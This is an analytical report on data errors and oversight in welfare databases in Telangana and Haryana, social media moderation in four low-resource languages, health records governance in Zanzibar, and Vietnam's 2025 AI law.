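The government that took office in December 2023 at first kept the same system for new ration cards. In May 2025 its civil supplies minister told officials to deactivate ineligible cards swiftly and to make physical checks "wherever necessary" (UNI, 2025), which left officials to decide when to check.

In at least one exercise, Telangana's staff made local enquiries about flagged cardholders before listing any for removal. The national government had flagged them because they had not collected rations for six months, which could mean fraud, but also illness or work in another city. After the enquiries, the state listed 76,842 names, according to Hyderabad News Hunt's *76,842 ration cards to be cancelled after ground-level verification*.

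The state also issued 1,632,810 new cards between 26 January 2025 and August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*. *Bhatti launches smart ration cards in Khammam* reports that about 10.6 million of the state's 11.5 million families had a card by then. That is 92% of families, so the rules on cars and jobs can't be keeping many people from cheap rice.

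The same kind of record check now matters more for pensions. About 600,000 people applied for Telangana's new pension scheme in August and September 2026. ETV Bharat's *CM Reddy To Formally Launch Telangana Cheyutha Pension Scheme Today* (2026) reports that officials checked applicants against land, vehicle, employment and tax records and then verified them in the field. It is unclear whether they used Samagra Vedika for this. The checks took time, and the state postponed the first payments from a festival in October to 19 November. A separate check of existing pensioners found payments made in the names of about 150,000 dead people.

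### Haryana's family database

In Haryana, a northern state next to Delhi, the government stopped Dhuli Chand's pension because its records listed him as dead. His family went to the district offices at least 10 times. In September 2022, six months after the pension stopped, Chand, aged 102, dressed as a bridegroom and rode a chariot to meet government officials, with a band playing and a placard announcing that he was alive.

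The Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) traces the error to the Parivar Pehchan Patra, a family identity database that Haryana made compulsory for welfare in 2020. It gives each family an eight-digit number and links its members to records of births, deaths, property, tax and electricity use. Unlike Telangana's system, it matches people by their Aadhaar numbers, which should cause fewer mix-ups between similar names. But an exact match does not help if the linked record is false or a clerk typed the wrong number. Haryana also uses software to estimate some families' incomes, and it makes the kind of errors seen in Kenya. One widow lost her pension when the database listed incomes of 600,000 rupees a year each for her and her nine-year-old granddaughter.

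Haryana sent staff to verify a family in person when electronic data were missing. A false death record did not trigger a visit because the data were present, even though they were wrong.

In August 2023 Haryana's chief minister told the state assembly that officials had stopped 63,353 old-age pensions because of the database and later found 44,050 of those people (70%) eligible. Telangana's 7.5% covers people who asked for a re-check of a cancelled ration card, whatever the reason for the cancellation, so the two rates are not comparable. Over three years, Haryana also stopped the pensions of about 330,000 elderly people and widows who were recorded as dead, and most of them probably had died.

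Complaints give a poor idea of the number of mistakes. The Indian Express' *Over 51,000 grievances filed under Parivar Pehchan Patra since 2022* (2026) reports 24,690 complaints about the database in 2022 and 2023, on subjects from misspelt names to caste. Even if every complaint had been about a wrongly stopped old-age pension, they would have accounted for little more than half of the 44,050 such cases. Complaints from people the database listed as dead took the longest to resolve, at 68 days on average, so a typical victim would miss at least two monthly payments.

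A correction in one database may also fail to reach the others. Ram Chander, a 60-year-old villager, got the family database to list him as alive in July 2022, but another government database still listed him as dead. The problem persisted in September 2026, when Surjan Singh, an 80-year-old in the city of Faridabad, submitted proof of life for the third time, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Dead’ in govt records, 80-yr-old Faridabad man await pension*. The family database listed him as a living pensioner, but the pension department listed him as dead. That same month, a widow named Nattho Devi told the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala that her pension had stopped because the database listed her as dead. She had also lost it for about seven months the year before.

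In October 2026, Haryana introduced text messages that alert a family when someone creates its identity number or adds a member, according to Amar Ujala. The alerts could help people like Sunita, a mother in the town of Sirsa who, Amar Ujala also reported, lost her ration card after five strangers appeared in her two-person family's record. The announced alerts do not cover a change of status to "dead" or a rise in recorded income. A message about either change, sent a month before a person's pension stops, would let them object while they still receive it.

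## Content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

Social media companies moderate content by using software and paid moderators to decide which posts to remove, hide or leave up. An official in Telangana who doubts that a family owns a car can visit the house, but a moderator usually has only the post, so she can't check it well unless she understands the language.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, studied content moderation in four low-resource languages with about 270 million speakers in total. Maghrebi Arabic is the group of dialects spoken in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Kiswahili, or Swahili, is the common language of much of East Africa. Tamil speakers live mainly in southern India and Sri Lanka, and Quechua is a family of indigenous languages in the Andes.

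### From post to appeal

Platforms keep the details of moderation secret. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, describes the usual path of a post, partly from interviews with moderators and with current and former staff of Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X:

1. Software checks the post. It may look for words on a list of slurs, and a classifier (a model that sorts posts into categories) scores how likely the post is to break a rule.
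2. If the score is very high, the software can remove the post or make it harder to find without asking anyone.
3. If the software is unsure, it passes the post to a human reviewer. Complaints from other users can also lead to a review.
4. The author can appeal, provided that the platform has told them what it did.

Every step depends on knowledge of the language:

| Step | What it needs | How it fails |
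|---|---|---|
| Word list | Current slurs in each dialect and spelling | Tamil caste slurs stay up, according to users |
| Classifier | Labelled examples of everyday writing | Models for Moroccan Arabic do worse than models for formal Arabic |
| Reviewer | Someone who knows the dialect | Kenyans review posts from Tanzania |
| Appeal | Rules and notices the user can read | Platforms often leave their rules untranslated |

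TikTok moderators told Elswah that a person always reviews posts from accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. Ordinary users are therefore the most exposed to the classifier's mistakes.

### Why everyday writing defeats the software

The text developers can easily get is often older or more formal than what people post. For Tamil, much of it comes from government documents and classical literature. For Quechua, companies have used Bible translations and colonial-era texts. Classifiers trained on such text face a severe distribution shift when applied to teenagers' comments.

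Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 AI experts who work on these languages. The experts described errors at several stages before the classifier even produces a score:

- **Identifying the language.** Many Arabic speakers write in "Arabizi", which uses Latin letters and numerals. Tamil speakers mix in English, as in "super-a-irukku" for something great. Some tools see Latin letters and label the text as English.
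- **Standardising the spelling.** Software shortens "baaaad" to "bad". In Tamil, "amma" means mother and "ama" means yes, but "aammaa" can be either an enthusiastic yes or part of a sexist insult. If the software picks the wrong word, it can miss the insult.
- **Splitting words into pieces.** Many models choose the pieces by counting which letters often occur together. The Quechua word "rimanqakuma" ("they will definitely speak") combines "rima" (speak), "nqa" (future) and "kuma" (emphasis). With little Quechua text to count, the software may cut it in the wrong places and lose the meaning.
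- **Reducing words to their roots.** One Tamil word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, gets shortened to the word for "sprout", which the classifier ignores.

More data would help with all of these, but so would better design. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that results improved significantly when the software split words by grammar instead of by frequency.

People also misspell words on purpose. Harassers flip the letters of the Tamil word for "dog" to get an insult past the software, while some Arabic speakers drop the dots from their letters because they expect the platform to suppress harmless political posts. If developers retrain the classifier to recognise disguised spellings, they will catch some harassers but may also make the harmless posts easier to suppress.

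### What CDT found in the four languages

In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared the four cases. They interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff and users, and held roundtables with 39 language-technology experts. They also surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries between April 2024 and March 2025.

| | Kiswahili | Maghrebi Arabic | Quechua | Tamil |
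|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 143 | 111 | 161 | 147 |
| Had a post removed or restricted | 22% | 41% | 42% | 58% |
| Worried about removal | 50% | 62% | 69% | 78% |
| Worried about hate speech | 76% | 77% | 77% | 82% |

These figures come from respondents' accounts of their own experience and are not error rates, since some of the removals were surely correct. Local partner organisations, several of which work on digital rights, distributed the survey, which may have affected who responded. Some people in the Quechua group posted only in Spanish, so their removals are not evidence of how well platforms handle Quechua. The low figure for Kiswahili could mean that moderation is more accurate there or that the software catches less.

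The interviews show how moderation problems differ between languages. Quechua speakers described too little moderation, and some wrote in Quechua when they expected a platform to remove the same words in Spanish. Arabic speakers complained mostly of too much moderation, especially of posts about the war in Gaza.

*Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) cites a journalist who said that she had reported death threats in Tamil and that the platform had found no violation. When she posted a screenshot of the abuse, the platform removed the screenshot.

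Users seldom blamed language for the removal of their posts. Of 83 Tamil respondents who gave a reason, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion and only one thought it didn't understand Tamil. Those 55 may be partly right, since platforms remove some posts at governments' request. Some platforms also ban material about the Tamil Tigers, the separatist group defeated in Sri Lanka's civil war, and better language data would not change that rule. But a user who receives only a vague notice about "community guidelines" cannot tell whether the post was removed because of censorship or a bad translation.

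### Reviewers who do not know the dialect

Human review should correct the software's mistakes, but companies often give posts to people who can't understand them properly:

- **Maghrebi Arabic.** Reviewers receive posts from anywhere in the Arab world, so a Tunisian may have to judge a dialect from the Gulf. Even within the Maghreb, "qar'a" is a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.
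- **Kiswahili.** Contractors in Nairobi hire almost only Kenyans to review posts from across East Africa.
- **Tamil.** American platforms often assign posts without regard to language. Some reviewers see only a machine translation into English and do not learn what the original language was.
- **Quechua.** A few reviewers cover many varieties, some of them very different. One company sometimes translated posts into Spanish by machine for review.

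These reviewers have the authority to remove a post but lack the knowledge to judge it, and such knowledge is one of the four conditions for meaningful oversight. A reviewer who can't read a post can only accept the software's decision or guess, and neither is a real check on the software.

Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to handle 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each item, too little time to look up an unfamiliar expression. Many leave because of trauma and low pay, and take what they have learned with them.

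The analysts who check moderators' work can lack the same local knowledge as the moderators. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, quotes a former moderator in Kenya who asked a quality analyst for help with Tanzanian posts. The analyst, also Kenyan, told the moderator to make a decision and discuss it later in training. If the decision was wrong, the moderator still lost marks.

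### How a reviewer's mistake becomes training data

Companies also use reviewers' decisions to train classifiers, so a reviewer's misunderstanding can still affect moderation after the reviewer has left. The Kiswahili word "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania, but in Kenya it more often means "gay". A Kenyan reviewer could easily mistake a friendly Tanzanian greeting for an insult.

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 Tanzanian posts containing such a word, of which 20 are abusive. They recognise 18 of those 20, but also misread a quarter of the 980 friendly posts:

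| | Labelled abusive | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 18 | 2 |
| Friendly posts | 245 | 735 |

Of the 263 posts labelled abusive, 245 (93%) are friendly. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would remove all 245 and, like the Indian insurer's claims model, would score very well against the same labels. Somebody has to ask Tanzanians to read a sample of the posts to find the mistake.

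CDT did not trace a particular mistake through this loop, so we don't know how often it happens. But one industry expert told Shahid and colleagues that the expert's company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they did not understand, which is how the loop would begin.

### Instagram and "Allahu Akbar"

Content creators in the Maghreb noticed that Instagram instantly hid any comment containing "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great"). Arabic speakers say it in prayer and to express joy, though some terrorists have also used it. If one such comment in 1,000 promotes violence, hiding them all suppresses 999 harmless comments for each harmful one.

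An expert who worked at Meta, Instagram's owner, told Shahid and colleagues that Western news articles mostly mention the phrase in connection with terrorism, so models trained on them learn that association. An interviewee in Elswah's Arabic study suggested that nobody on the development team knew enough to object. Elswah worked on both studies and the interviewees are anonymous, so they could be the same person. Their explanation is plausible, but Meta has not confirmed it.

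If it is right, Meta had several chances to catch the mistake:

1. **Choosing the training data.** Developers could have added everyday comments by Arabic speakers, such as prayers and congratulations.
2. **Labelling.** Native speakers could have marked the ordinary uses as harmless.
3. **Testing before release.** A few hundred normal comments from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia would have shown the software hiding the phrase again and again.
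4. **Setting the threshold.** Instagram hid the comments instantly, apparently before any reviewer saw them. It could have required human review when a common religious phrase was the only reason for suspicion.
5. **Monitoring.** Staff could have listed the phrases that the software hid most often and asked an Arabic speaker to read the list.
6. **Appeal.** Instagram could have told the authors. A hidden comment can look normal to the person who wrote it, who then has no reason to appeal.

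Testing before release was probably the best opportunity to catch the problem, and it would have taken one Arabic speaker very little time. Sending every such comment to a reviewer would be expensive and would help only if the reviewer knew the phrase.

### How far companies cause the shortage of data

Shahid and colleagues argue that data in these languages is scarce partly because of companies' choices. Speakers write enormous amounts on social media, but the platforms control access to what they write. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study public posts, and TikTok limited its research access to the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee said companies had become more cautious about sharing data since the release of ChatGPT because they were competing to build their own language models.

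The argument also concerns spending. A former Meta employee said the company's safety team prioritized the United States because most revenue came from Western markets. Small companies that had built datasets said big platforms wanted the data only if it was free. A Quechua linguist said Google had proposed that her group work as volunteers.

Limited access explains why a university in Tanzania lacks data, but not why a platform's own classifier is poor. Experts inside the companies told Shahid and colleagues that they could get user data easily. The companies lack accurate labels and people who know the dialects, and they could pay for both. The argument that companies spend too little is therefore stronger, although it rests mostly on interviews with people who would benefit from more funding.

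After the 2019 Easter Sunday bombings in Sri Lanka, people criticised an American platform for having no hate-speech classifiers in Tamil or Sinhala, the country's main languages. A former policy employee told Bhatia and Elswah that the company then deployed a tool that curbed hate speech in those languages. The employee was unsure whether the company had lacked the resources earlier or had been unwilling to use them.

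### The companies' position

Company staff told CDT that applying the same rules everywhere treats users equally, is easier to manage across billions of posts, and makes it harder for an authoritarian government to demand special rules. The last reason is serious. TikTok adapts some of its rules to local norms, and Elswah and colleagues warn that this approach can suppress speech about women's rights or LGBTQ+ issues. But a platform can apply the same rules everywhere and still assign Tamil posts to moderators who read Tamil.

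Staff also said that building tools for small languages was difficult and expensive. An Indian company said the same about Tamil, so this is not only an excuse by American firms, though it is more convincing from a small company than from Meta.

Meta has admitted failures in Sri Lanka, where incitement on social media preceded riots in 2018. In 2020 it apologised for "the very real human rights impacts" and promised to hire more speakers of Tamil and Sinhala. It says its regional teams compile lists of slurs by studying local language and culture. By 2025 it planned to rely more on users' reports of hateful posts and less on automatic detection. User reports are a poor substitute for Tamil-speaking staff if reporting doesn't work. In the Tamil study's survey, about 63% of respondents who had reported a post said it had stayed up.

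Personal contacts at a platform can work much better than its reporting system. A Tanzanian content creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that was impersonating her relative. After a month she emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone in less than two hours.

### Datasets built by the people who speak the language

Researchers and activists have already done some of the work that companies say is too expensive. Tattle, an Indian group, publishes a free list of more than 600 slurs in Indian languages, including Tamil, and keeps updating it with new misspellings. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, builds datasets for African languages. *Findings of the Shared Task on Abusive Tamil and Malayalam Text* by Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues (2025) describes a competition in which teams received labelled examples of online abuse against women and built systems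 to detect it.

Local labellers can notice abuse that outsiders miss. A Tamil researcher worked with women who had experienced online harassment. The women recognised "you are my sweetheart", sent by a stranger, as part of a familiar pattern. The researcher expected that the mostly male gig workers companies hire would mark it as harmless.

Such datasets need constant updating. During the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, people spread hatred with the word "madoadoa" ("spots"). By the 2022 election they were using a phrase from a popular song instead. A list of slurs also can't distinguish an insult from a victim's screenshot of it, so someone still has to look at the context.

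Volunteers can't label data indefinitely. One researcher said that labelling Quechua data took months because she couldn't hurry people who were helping out of generosity. Platforms that use the data could pay for the labelling and let the community control how others use the results.

### Hiring reviewers by dialect

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, hires reviewers from each country to check posts from that country. Digital-rights activists praised the results, but CDT did not measure the reviewers' accuracy. The site has about three million users a day, and its approach would be harder to copy on a much larger platform.

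A platform would also have to know which dialect a post is in. Language identification software often gets this wrong, but the poster's country is a reasonable starting point. Reviewers could have an "I don't understand this" button that they could use without being marked down. It would cost little, and the company could use the responses to see which dialects it lacks reviewers for.

Reviewers who know the language can still be unfair. Shahid and colleagues cite a study of the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, where moderators from dominant ethnic groups shaped what counted as hate speech and those from minorities had little influence. A company therefore needs reviewers from different groups and a way to resolve disagreements. If it reduces every disagreement to one label before training, the classifier can't learn that a word is an insult in one region and harmless in another.

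### Giving researchers access

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms. Shahid and colleagues want regulators to consider the needs of people who study low-resource languages. They also want platforms to publish, for each language, the share of harmful posts that the software catches and the share of flagged posts that are actually harmful. Platforms could do this without releasing anyone's posts.

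Privacy is a good reason to limit access to data, especially where a government might use it to identify its critics. Some researchers instead ask users to donate their data, including WhatsApp messages, but this is slow and produces small, uneven samples.

### Newer language models

Neither CDT's comparison nor the interviews by Shahid and colleagues measured how accurately any model handles the four languages. The models the experts criticised by name, such as Google's mBERT and Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa, are also several years old. Newer language models are far more capable and may understand mixed Tamil and English or informal Kiswahili much better, so the experts' complaints are not good evidence against today's models.

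The evidence on Quechua is less encouraging. In *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently*, Thakur (2026) studied Quechua women influencers on TikTok and YouTube during 2025 and concluded that the platforms' AI tools still performed worse in Quechua. This finding applies to the tools the platforms had chosen, which may not be the best available.

A better model could help reviewers even if it didn't make the moderation decisions. It could translate a post more accurately, identify the dialect, and explain that a phrase has two meanings. It could also give a confident but wrong explanation, which a reviewer who doesn't know the language could not detect.

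Before relying on a new model, a platform should test it separately on each dialect, including posts in Latin letters, and compare its decisions with those of native speakers. The platform could use a random sample of posts to measure wrongful removals, but the sample would contain too few violations to show how many the model misses. To measure that, the platform could add several hundred posts that native speakers have already identified as abusive.

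## Health data rules in Zanzibar's public clinics

The Ministry of Health in Zanzibar, a semi-autonomous group of islands in Tanzania, has far less money than Meta, which could pay for better Tamil data. Zanzibar has 1.9 million people and is short of more than 3,900 health workers, about 35% of the number it needs. Health workers there must treat patients and also keep the records that any local AI model would be trained on.

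*Operationalizing health data governance for AI innovation in low-resource government health systems*, by Li, Wandella and colleagues, is the fullest account of an attempt to put rules for those records into practice. Two of the four authors work for D-tree, a non-profit organisation that has supported the ministry for more than ten years and led much of the work. One works in the ministry's technology unit and one at the University of Southampton. A foundation funded D-tree's work, and the ministry approved the article for publication. The authors are well placed to describe the obstacles they met, but less well placed to judge whether their own solutions worked. They also finished the article in April 2024, before most staff had received any training in the new rules.

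### From a home visit to the national database

Zanzibar's community health programme, Jamii ni Afya ("Community is Health"), has covered all the islands since August 2021. Its 2,300 community health workers are volunteers who receive a stipend. Layer, Slim and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey of Zanzibar's Digitally Enabled Community Health Program to National Scale*, a report by D-tree and the ministry, describe how a record travels:

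1. The worker visits a family and enters their answers in a phone app. Someone the programme has not reached leaves no record. In March 2023 that was about a fifth of the population.
2. The phone saves the record and sends it when there is a connection. Until then nobody else can see it.
3. A supervisor at a health facility sees the workers' data in another app, and district managers see it on a dashboard. They can notice that a worker's visits have stopped, but a false answer that looks plausible will probably get past them.
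4. Software passes data to DHIS2, the reporting system that more than 70 countries use for health statistics. The link moves the data without interpreting them, so technical staff on both sides have to agree beforehand what each item means. If they misunderstand each other, a wrong number arrives in the right format.

Clinic records in most DHIS2 countries still start on paper. *Coaching visits and supportive supervision for primary care facilities* (Asiedu, Haws and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in Ghana. Staff write each patient in a register and add up the month's cases on a form, then they or a district data manager type the totals into the database. Errors can enter each time someone copies a figure, or earlier, when staff classify a case. At clinics with poor data, only 61% of staff could tell a new case of malaria from an old one (a patient who tests positive again within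 28 days), so one illness could be counted twice.

Sometimes there is no register. *How Can Community Data Be Leveraged to Advance Primary Health Care* cites health workers in Kenya and Malawi who kept records in children's exercise books or on cardboard boxes.

### When a blank could mean zero

On the Tanzanian mainland, which has a separate health ministry, DHIS2 replaces every reported zero with an empty cell because the zeros slowed the servers. A hospital with no newborn deaths in a month therefore looks the same as one that sent no report, as Shabani, Salim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting missing babies in Tanzania*. Ghana seems to have the opposite problem. Its hospitals' field for premature births contained only zeros for six years, presumably because nobody was filling it in.

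This can change a result substantially. Shabani and colleagues used the mainland's database to calculate a newborn death rate of 5.9 per 1,000 births for 2024, compared with 24 in a national household survey. *Data quality assessment of maternal and newborn indicators* (Akuze, Otieno and colleagues, 2026) used the same database for 2015 to 2022 and reported rates between 32 and 48.

The blanks probably explain much of the difference. Shabani's team divided all recorded deaths by all recorded births, while Akuze's team averaged the monthly rates of individual facilities and left out months with a blank. A clinic with 10 births a month and one death in a year has a true rate of 1 in 120, or about 8 per 1,000. If the 11 months without a death are left blank and so excluded, the rate becomes 1 in 10, or 100 per 1,000. Other causes that Akuze and colleagues suggest, such as different definitions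 of a newborn death, may also contribute.

### Gaps that follow a pattern

Missing records do the most damage when they are missing for a reason connected with what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a district has 100 clinics. The 80 with electricity see 100 malaria cases each and report them all. The 20 without electricity see 200 each but report only half. The ministry has 12,000 treatments and uses a model trained on the records to share them out:

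| | 80 clinics with power | 20 clinics without power |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 8,000 (67%) | 4,000 (33%) |
| Recorded cases | 8,000 (80%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Treatments sent | 9,600 | 2,400 |
| Surplus or shortage | 1,600 too many | 1,600 too few |

The database contains 83% of all cases, but the 2,000 missing cases are not spread evenly across clinics. If every clinic had reported five cases in six, the recorded shares and the deliveries would have been correct. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because ten years of these records would still put 20% of cases in the clinics without power. The error may also grow over time, because a clinic that runs out of malaria tests confirms fewer cases, and the next year's model then allocates it fewer supplies.

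The ministry could double the figures from the clinics without power, but only if it knew that they report half their cases. It would have to learn that from outside the database, for example by sending someone to read the registers.

In Kenya, Akuze and colleagues found that the share of small clinics reporting any data on mothers and newborns during the year fell from 81% to 54% between 2019 and 2023, while hospitals stayed at 95–98%. Across five countries, only 26% of 22,166 facilities reported in every month they were expected to. That figure understates reporting by small clinics, because a month counted only if the facility recorded at least one event, and a village dispensary may have no births in a month.

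In *Machine learning for maternal health*, Fredriksson, Fulcher and colleagues (2022) trained models on the records of 38,787 pregnant women in the Zanzibar programme that preceded Jamii ni Afya. The models were meant to predict at enrolment which women would give birth at home, so that health workers could give them extra support. The best model for this purpose identified 74% of the home births and 72% of the births in health facilities.

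The researchers excluded about 14% of the women who enrolled because there was no record of where they gave birth. The researchers suspected that some of these women had travelled to relatives to give birth and that others did not want to tell the health worker they had given birth at home. The excluded women therefore probably included many of those the model was meant to find. If half of the excluded women gave birth at home, the true share of home births was about 27%, compared with 23.5% in the data. The researchers also tested the model only on women whose place of delivery was recorded, so its accuracy for the others is unknown.

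Information on education and housing was also missing for a third of the women, partly because health workers collected it at a visit a week after the birth. The researchers filled the gaps mostly with values from similar women. The newer programme collects this information at the first visit, a simple and sensible fix.

### Informed consent

Patients who agree to treatment have not necessarily agreed to let a university train a model on their records. Li and colleagues found that the two kinds of consent are easy to confuse, especially when the patient is in pain or wants to please the nurse. Many data terms have no simple translation. Patients who can't read have to agree aloud, which is harder to document. Some health workers don't ask at all, because they assume everyone would say yes or fear the question will frighten people away.

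D-tree surveyed 97 people enrolled in the community programme and found that 44% did not know who could see their data and 32% did not know why health workers collected it. But only 1% had concerns about health staff and government seeing their data, and 5% about foreign universities receiving it without names. More than 95% were open to hearing more about how others used their data.

I would not read much into the low level of concern. People who don't know who sees their records can't easily judge the risk, and people surveyed by an organisation that supports their health care may understate their concerns out of politeness. The survey also missed anyone who had declined to enrol.

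Refusals can also create systematic gaps in the data. Some respondents were ashamed of their condition and did not want others to know. If people with HIV refuse more often than others, a model will learn less about them. The question is still worth asking, but developers need to know how many people refused and, as far as possible, which groups they belong to.

Li and colleagues had not yet tried a new way of asking. Of the three parts of their account, this one shows the least progress.

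### Access and security

In 2022 the ministry paid a consultant to write its first policy on protecting and sharing data. Then nothing happened, partly because two units shared responsibility for data and neither clearly owned the policy. Officials decided case by case who could see what. Some staff could not get data they needed for their work.

D-tree brought the units together, and the ministry formed a committee. The committee decided it could not afford to carry out the whole policy at once, so it prioritized data access and security. D-tree and the ministry wrote guidelines that name someone responsible for each dataset, classify data by confidentiality, and explain how staff and outsiders apply for access. Outside researchers must sign an agreement on what they will do with the data. For security, a consultant examined the ministry's main systems, wrote standards, and spent a week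 training staff who would then teach their colleagues.

All this took about 18 months. The team considered systems that let researchers analyse data without taking a copy, but Zanzibar could not afford to run them. The team also arranged for officials to share experiences with Kenya's health ministry. Two of the same D-tree staff co-wrote *Advancing Expertise in Health Data Governance* (Bett, Mugo and colleagues, 2023), which describes that exchange.

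Stricter access can make errors harder to find. To check a database entry against a paper register, a supervisor needs the patient's name or a code that leads to it. The guidelines also suggest that technical staff make small random changes to values before they share data with outsiders. This protects patients, but if a health worker had written 120/80 for every patient without measuring anyone's blood pressure, the changes would hide the repeated readings.

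Software can look for health workers who collect data carelessly by checking the original data. In the field test in *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (2020), a program's results matched human monitors' judgments for about 67% of the health workers. The program flagged another 17% whom the monitors had judged careful. These workers may have taken more care while someone was watching, or the program may have been wrong, so a flag is a reason to visit a clinic but not to punish anyone.

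A workable compromise is to give supervisors access to named records for their own clinics, log each access, and send outsiders only coded data. Too little access is already a problem elsewhere. *Barriers and facilitators of the effective use of DHIS2 data*, a January 2026 study from Uganda, lists a lack of logins and user rights among the obstacles for staff.

### Data quality

A project that collects data specially for AI can choose what to record and whom to include, but it must keep paying for collection to keep the data current. Routine records stay current at little extra cost, but they cover only the people the health service reaches, and managers limit the number of questions to spare busy staff.

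Li and colleagues trace many of the remaining faults to conditions in the clinics. Staff can't record a blood pressure if the monitor is broken. Those without the right training may enter the wrong cause of death. Some may misreport deliberately if they expect to be blamed for a death that better care would have prevented.

The team recommends training, and a written description of each dataset so that developers know who is missing from it. But it concludes that rules alone will not produce data good enough for AI while clinics lack staff, equipment and reliable power. The same shortages would make it hard for clinics to meet a legal duty to keep accurate data. Even an accurate model may be useless there, since a warning that a newborn is likely to die helps only if the hospital has the equipment to save the child.

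### Whether audits and entry checks work

The best recent evidence comes from Ghana. In 2021 teams of three officials visited 231 clinics three times each. They compared malaria registers with the national database, coached staff on the errors and showed them how to chart their own figures. Asiedu and colleagues report large improvements:

| | Before | During the visits | 1–3 months after | 4–7 months after |
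|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected entries present | 62% | 87% | 94% | 95% |
| Indicators with an error | 37% | 18% | 10% | 8% |

People from the project that ran the visits also evaluated them, without a comparison group. The project had chosen clinics because their data had been bad in the previous six months, so some would have improved anyway. But the improvement was large and lasted for months after the last visit, so the coaching probably caused a good part of it.

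An "error" here meant a gap of more than 10% between the register and the database. The visits could therefore reveal copying mistakes, but not patients missing from both records or a fever that a nurse had wrongly recorded as malaria.

Each visit took about four hours. With three officials on each of three visits, that is 36 hours per clinic, or about 8,300 hours in total, not counting travel or clinic staff's time. Results like these can also fade. *Measuring the impact of the network for improving quality of care* (2025) reports that a multi-country programme could not sustain its work on data quality because it had not made that work part of the wider health information system.

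Automated checks are easier to repeat than manual ones. *A bespoke, real-time surveillance system for malaria elimination in Cambodia* (2026) describes a system that rejects entries with missing required fields and flags impossible numbers. Such a check would catch a child's weight of 280 kg, but not 28 kg typed instead of 18 kg. Cambodian officials therefore also make monthly visits to clinics with unusual trends and compare their logbooks with the database. The paper gives no measurement of how much either method helps.

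Someone also has to follow up on the problems that checks find. In *Attitude and practices of district-level HMIS managers towards malaria routine reporting* (2026), all 34 Ugandan data managers reviewed the reports they received, and 75.8% said they documented mistakes, but only 31.6% could show any of this documentation. The number of facilities per manager ranged from 6 to 1,043. A manager with 1,043 monthly reports who did nothing but review them would have about nine minutes for each.

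### Who pays for better records

Ugandan staff in the January 2026 study complained about having to copy paper records into a computer. If a nurse sees 40 patients a day and spends two extra minutes copying each record, that takes 80 minutes, enough time to see eight more patients for ten minutes each. A ministry that wants better data should first look for something to drop, such as the paper copy or questions whose answers nobody uses.

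Staff have more reason to keep good records when they benefit from them. In 2017 managers in Zanzibar saw on their dashboard that 37% of women were paying for pregnancy care that should have been free. Clinics had run out of chemicals for the tests and were charging women to cover the cost of more. The managers had long known about the charges but could not prove them. They used the figures to get a bigger budget, and the share of women paying fell to 1%.

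Jamii ni Afya, the programme that produced those figures, still depended on donors in 2023. It cost about $1.70 per person a year, of which the government paid $0.30. According to Layer and colleagues, the government promised to raise its contribution by 25% a year for four years and to cover the full cost by the end of 2026. Those two promises are consistent only if each increase is a quarter of the total cost, because raising $0.30 by 25% four times gives $0.73.

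## Vietnam's AI law and the policy tools other developing countries are considering

Unlike the guidelines from Zanzibar's ministry, which cover the records of one health service, Vietnam's AI law covers every sector, except for systems used solely for defence, security or cryptography. The National Assembly adopted it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sets out duties on data quality and human intervention for high-risk systems only. The practical effect of these duties depends on Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, and the prime minister's list of high-risk systems, dated 30 June.

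Under the law, a developer builds or trains a system, a provider puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer uses it in its work. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, its doctors are users, and its patients are "affected persons".

### Three tiers of risk

| Tier | What puts a system there | Provider's duties before use | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | It can significantly harm life, health, rights or national interests | Classify it, notify the Ministry of Science and Technology, complete a conformity assessment | Periodic, and on signs of a violation |
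| Medium | People may not realise that they are dealing with AI or with content it made | Classify it and notify the ministry | Reports, random checks or independent assessments |
| Low | Everything else | Classify it | After incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it |

Providers classify their own systems. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) notes that they are legally responsible for getting the classification right, and the authorities can order a reclassification or suspend a system if they find a false declaration.

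A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. An outside body must assess some systems. For the rest, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body. The provider must repeat the assessment after any significant change.

### The duties on data and human control

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage "training, testing, and operational data to ensure quality within technical capacity". The provider must also keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene. The deployer must use the system for its stated purpose, keep data safe and confidential, and make sure people can intervene during use.

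Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* describes the more detailed rules in Article 15 of the decree. Providers must ensure the "quality, suitability and representativeness" of their data as far as necessary to limit risks. They must also tell deployers about safe operating conditions and known risks. Deployers must watch for deviations and maintain a way for people to supervise the system.

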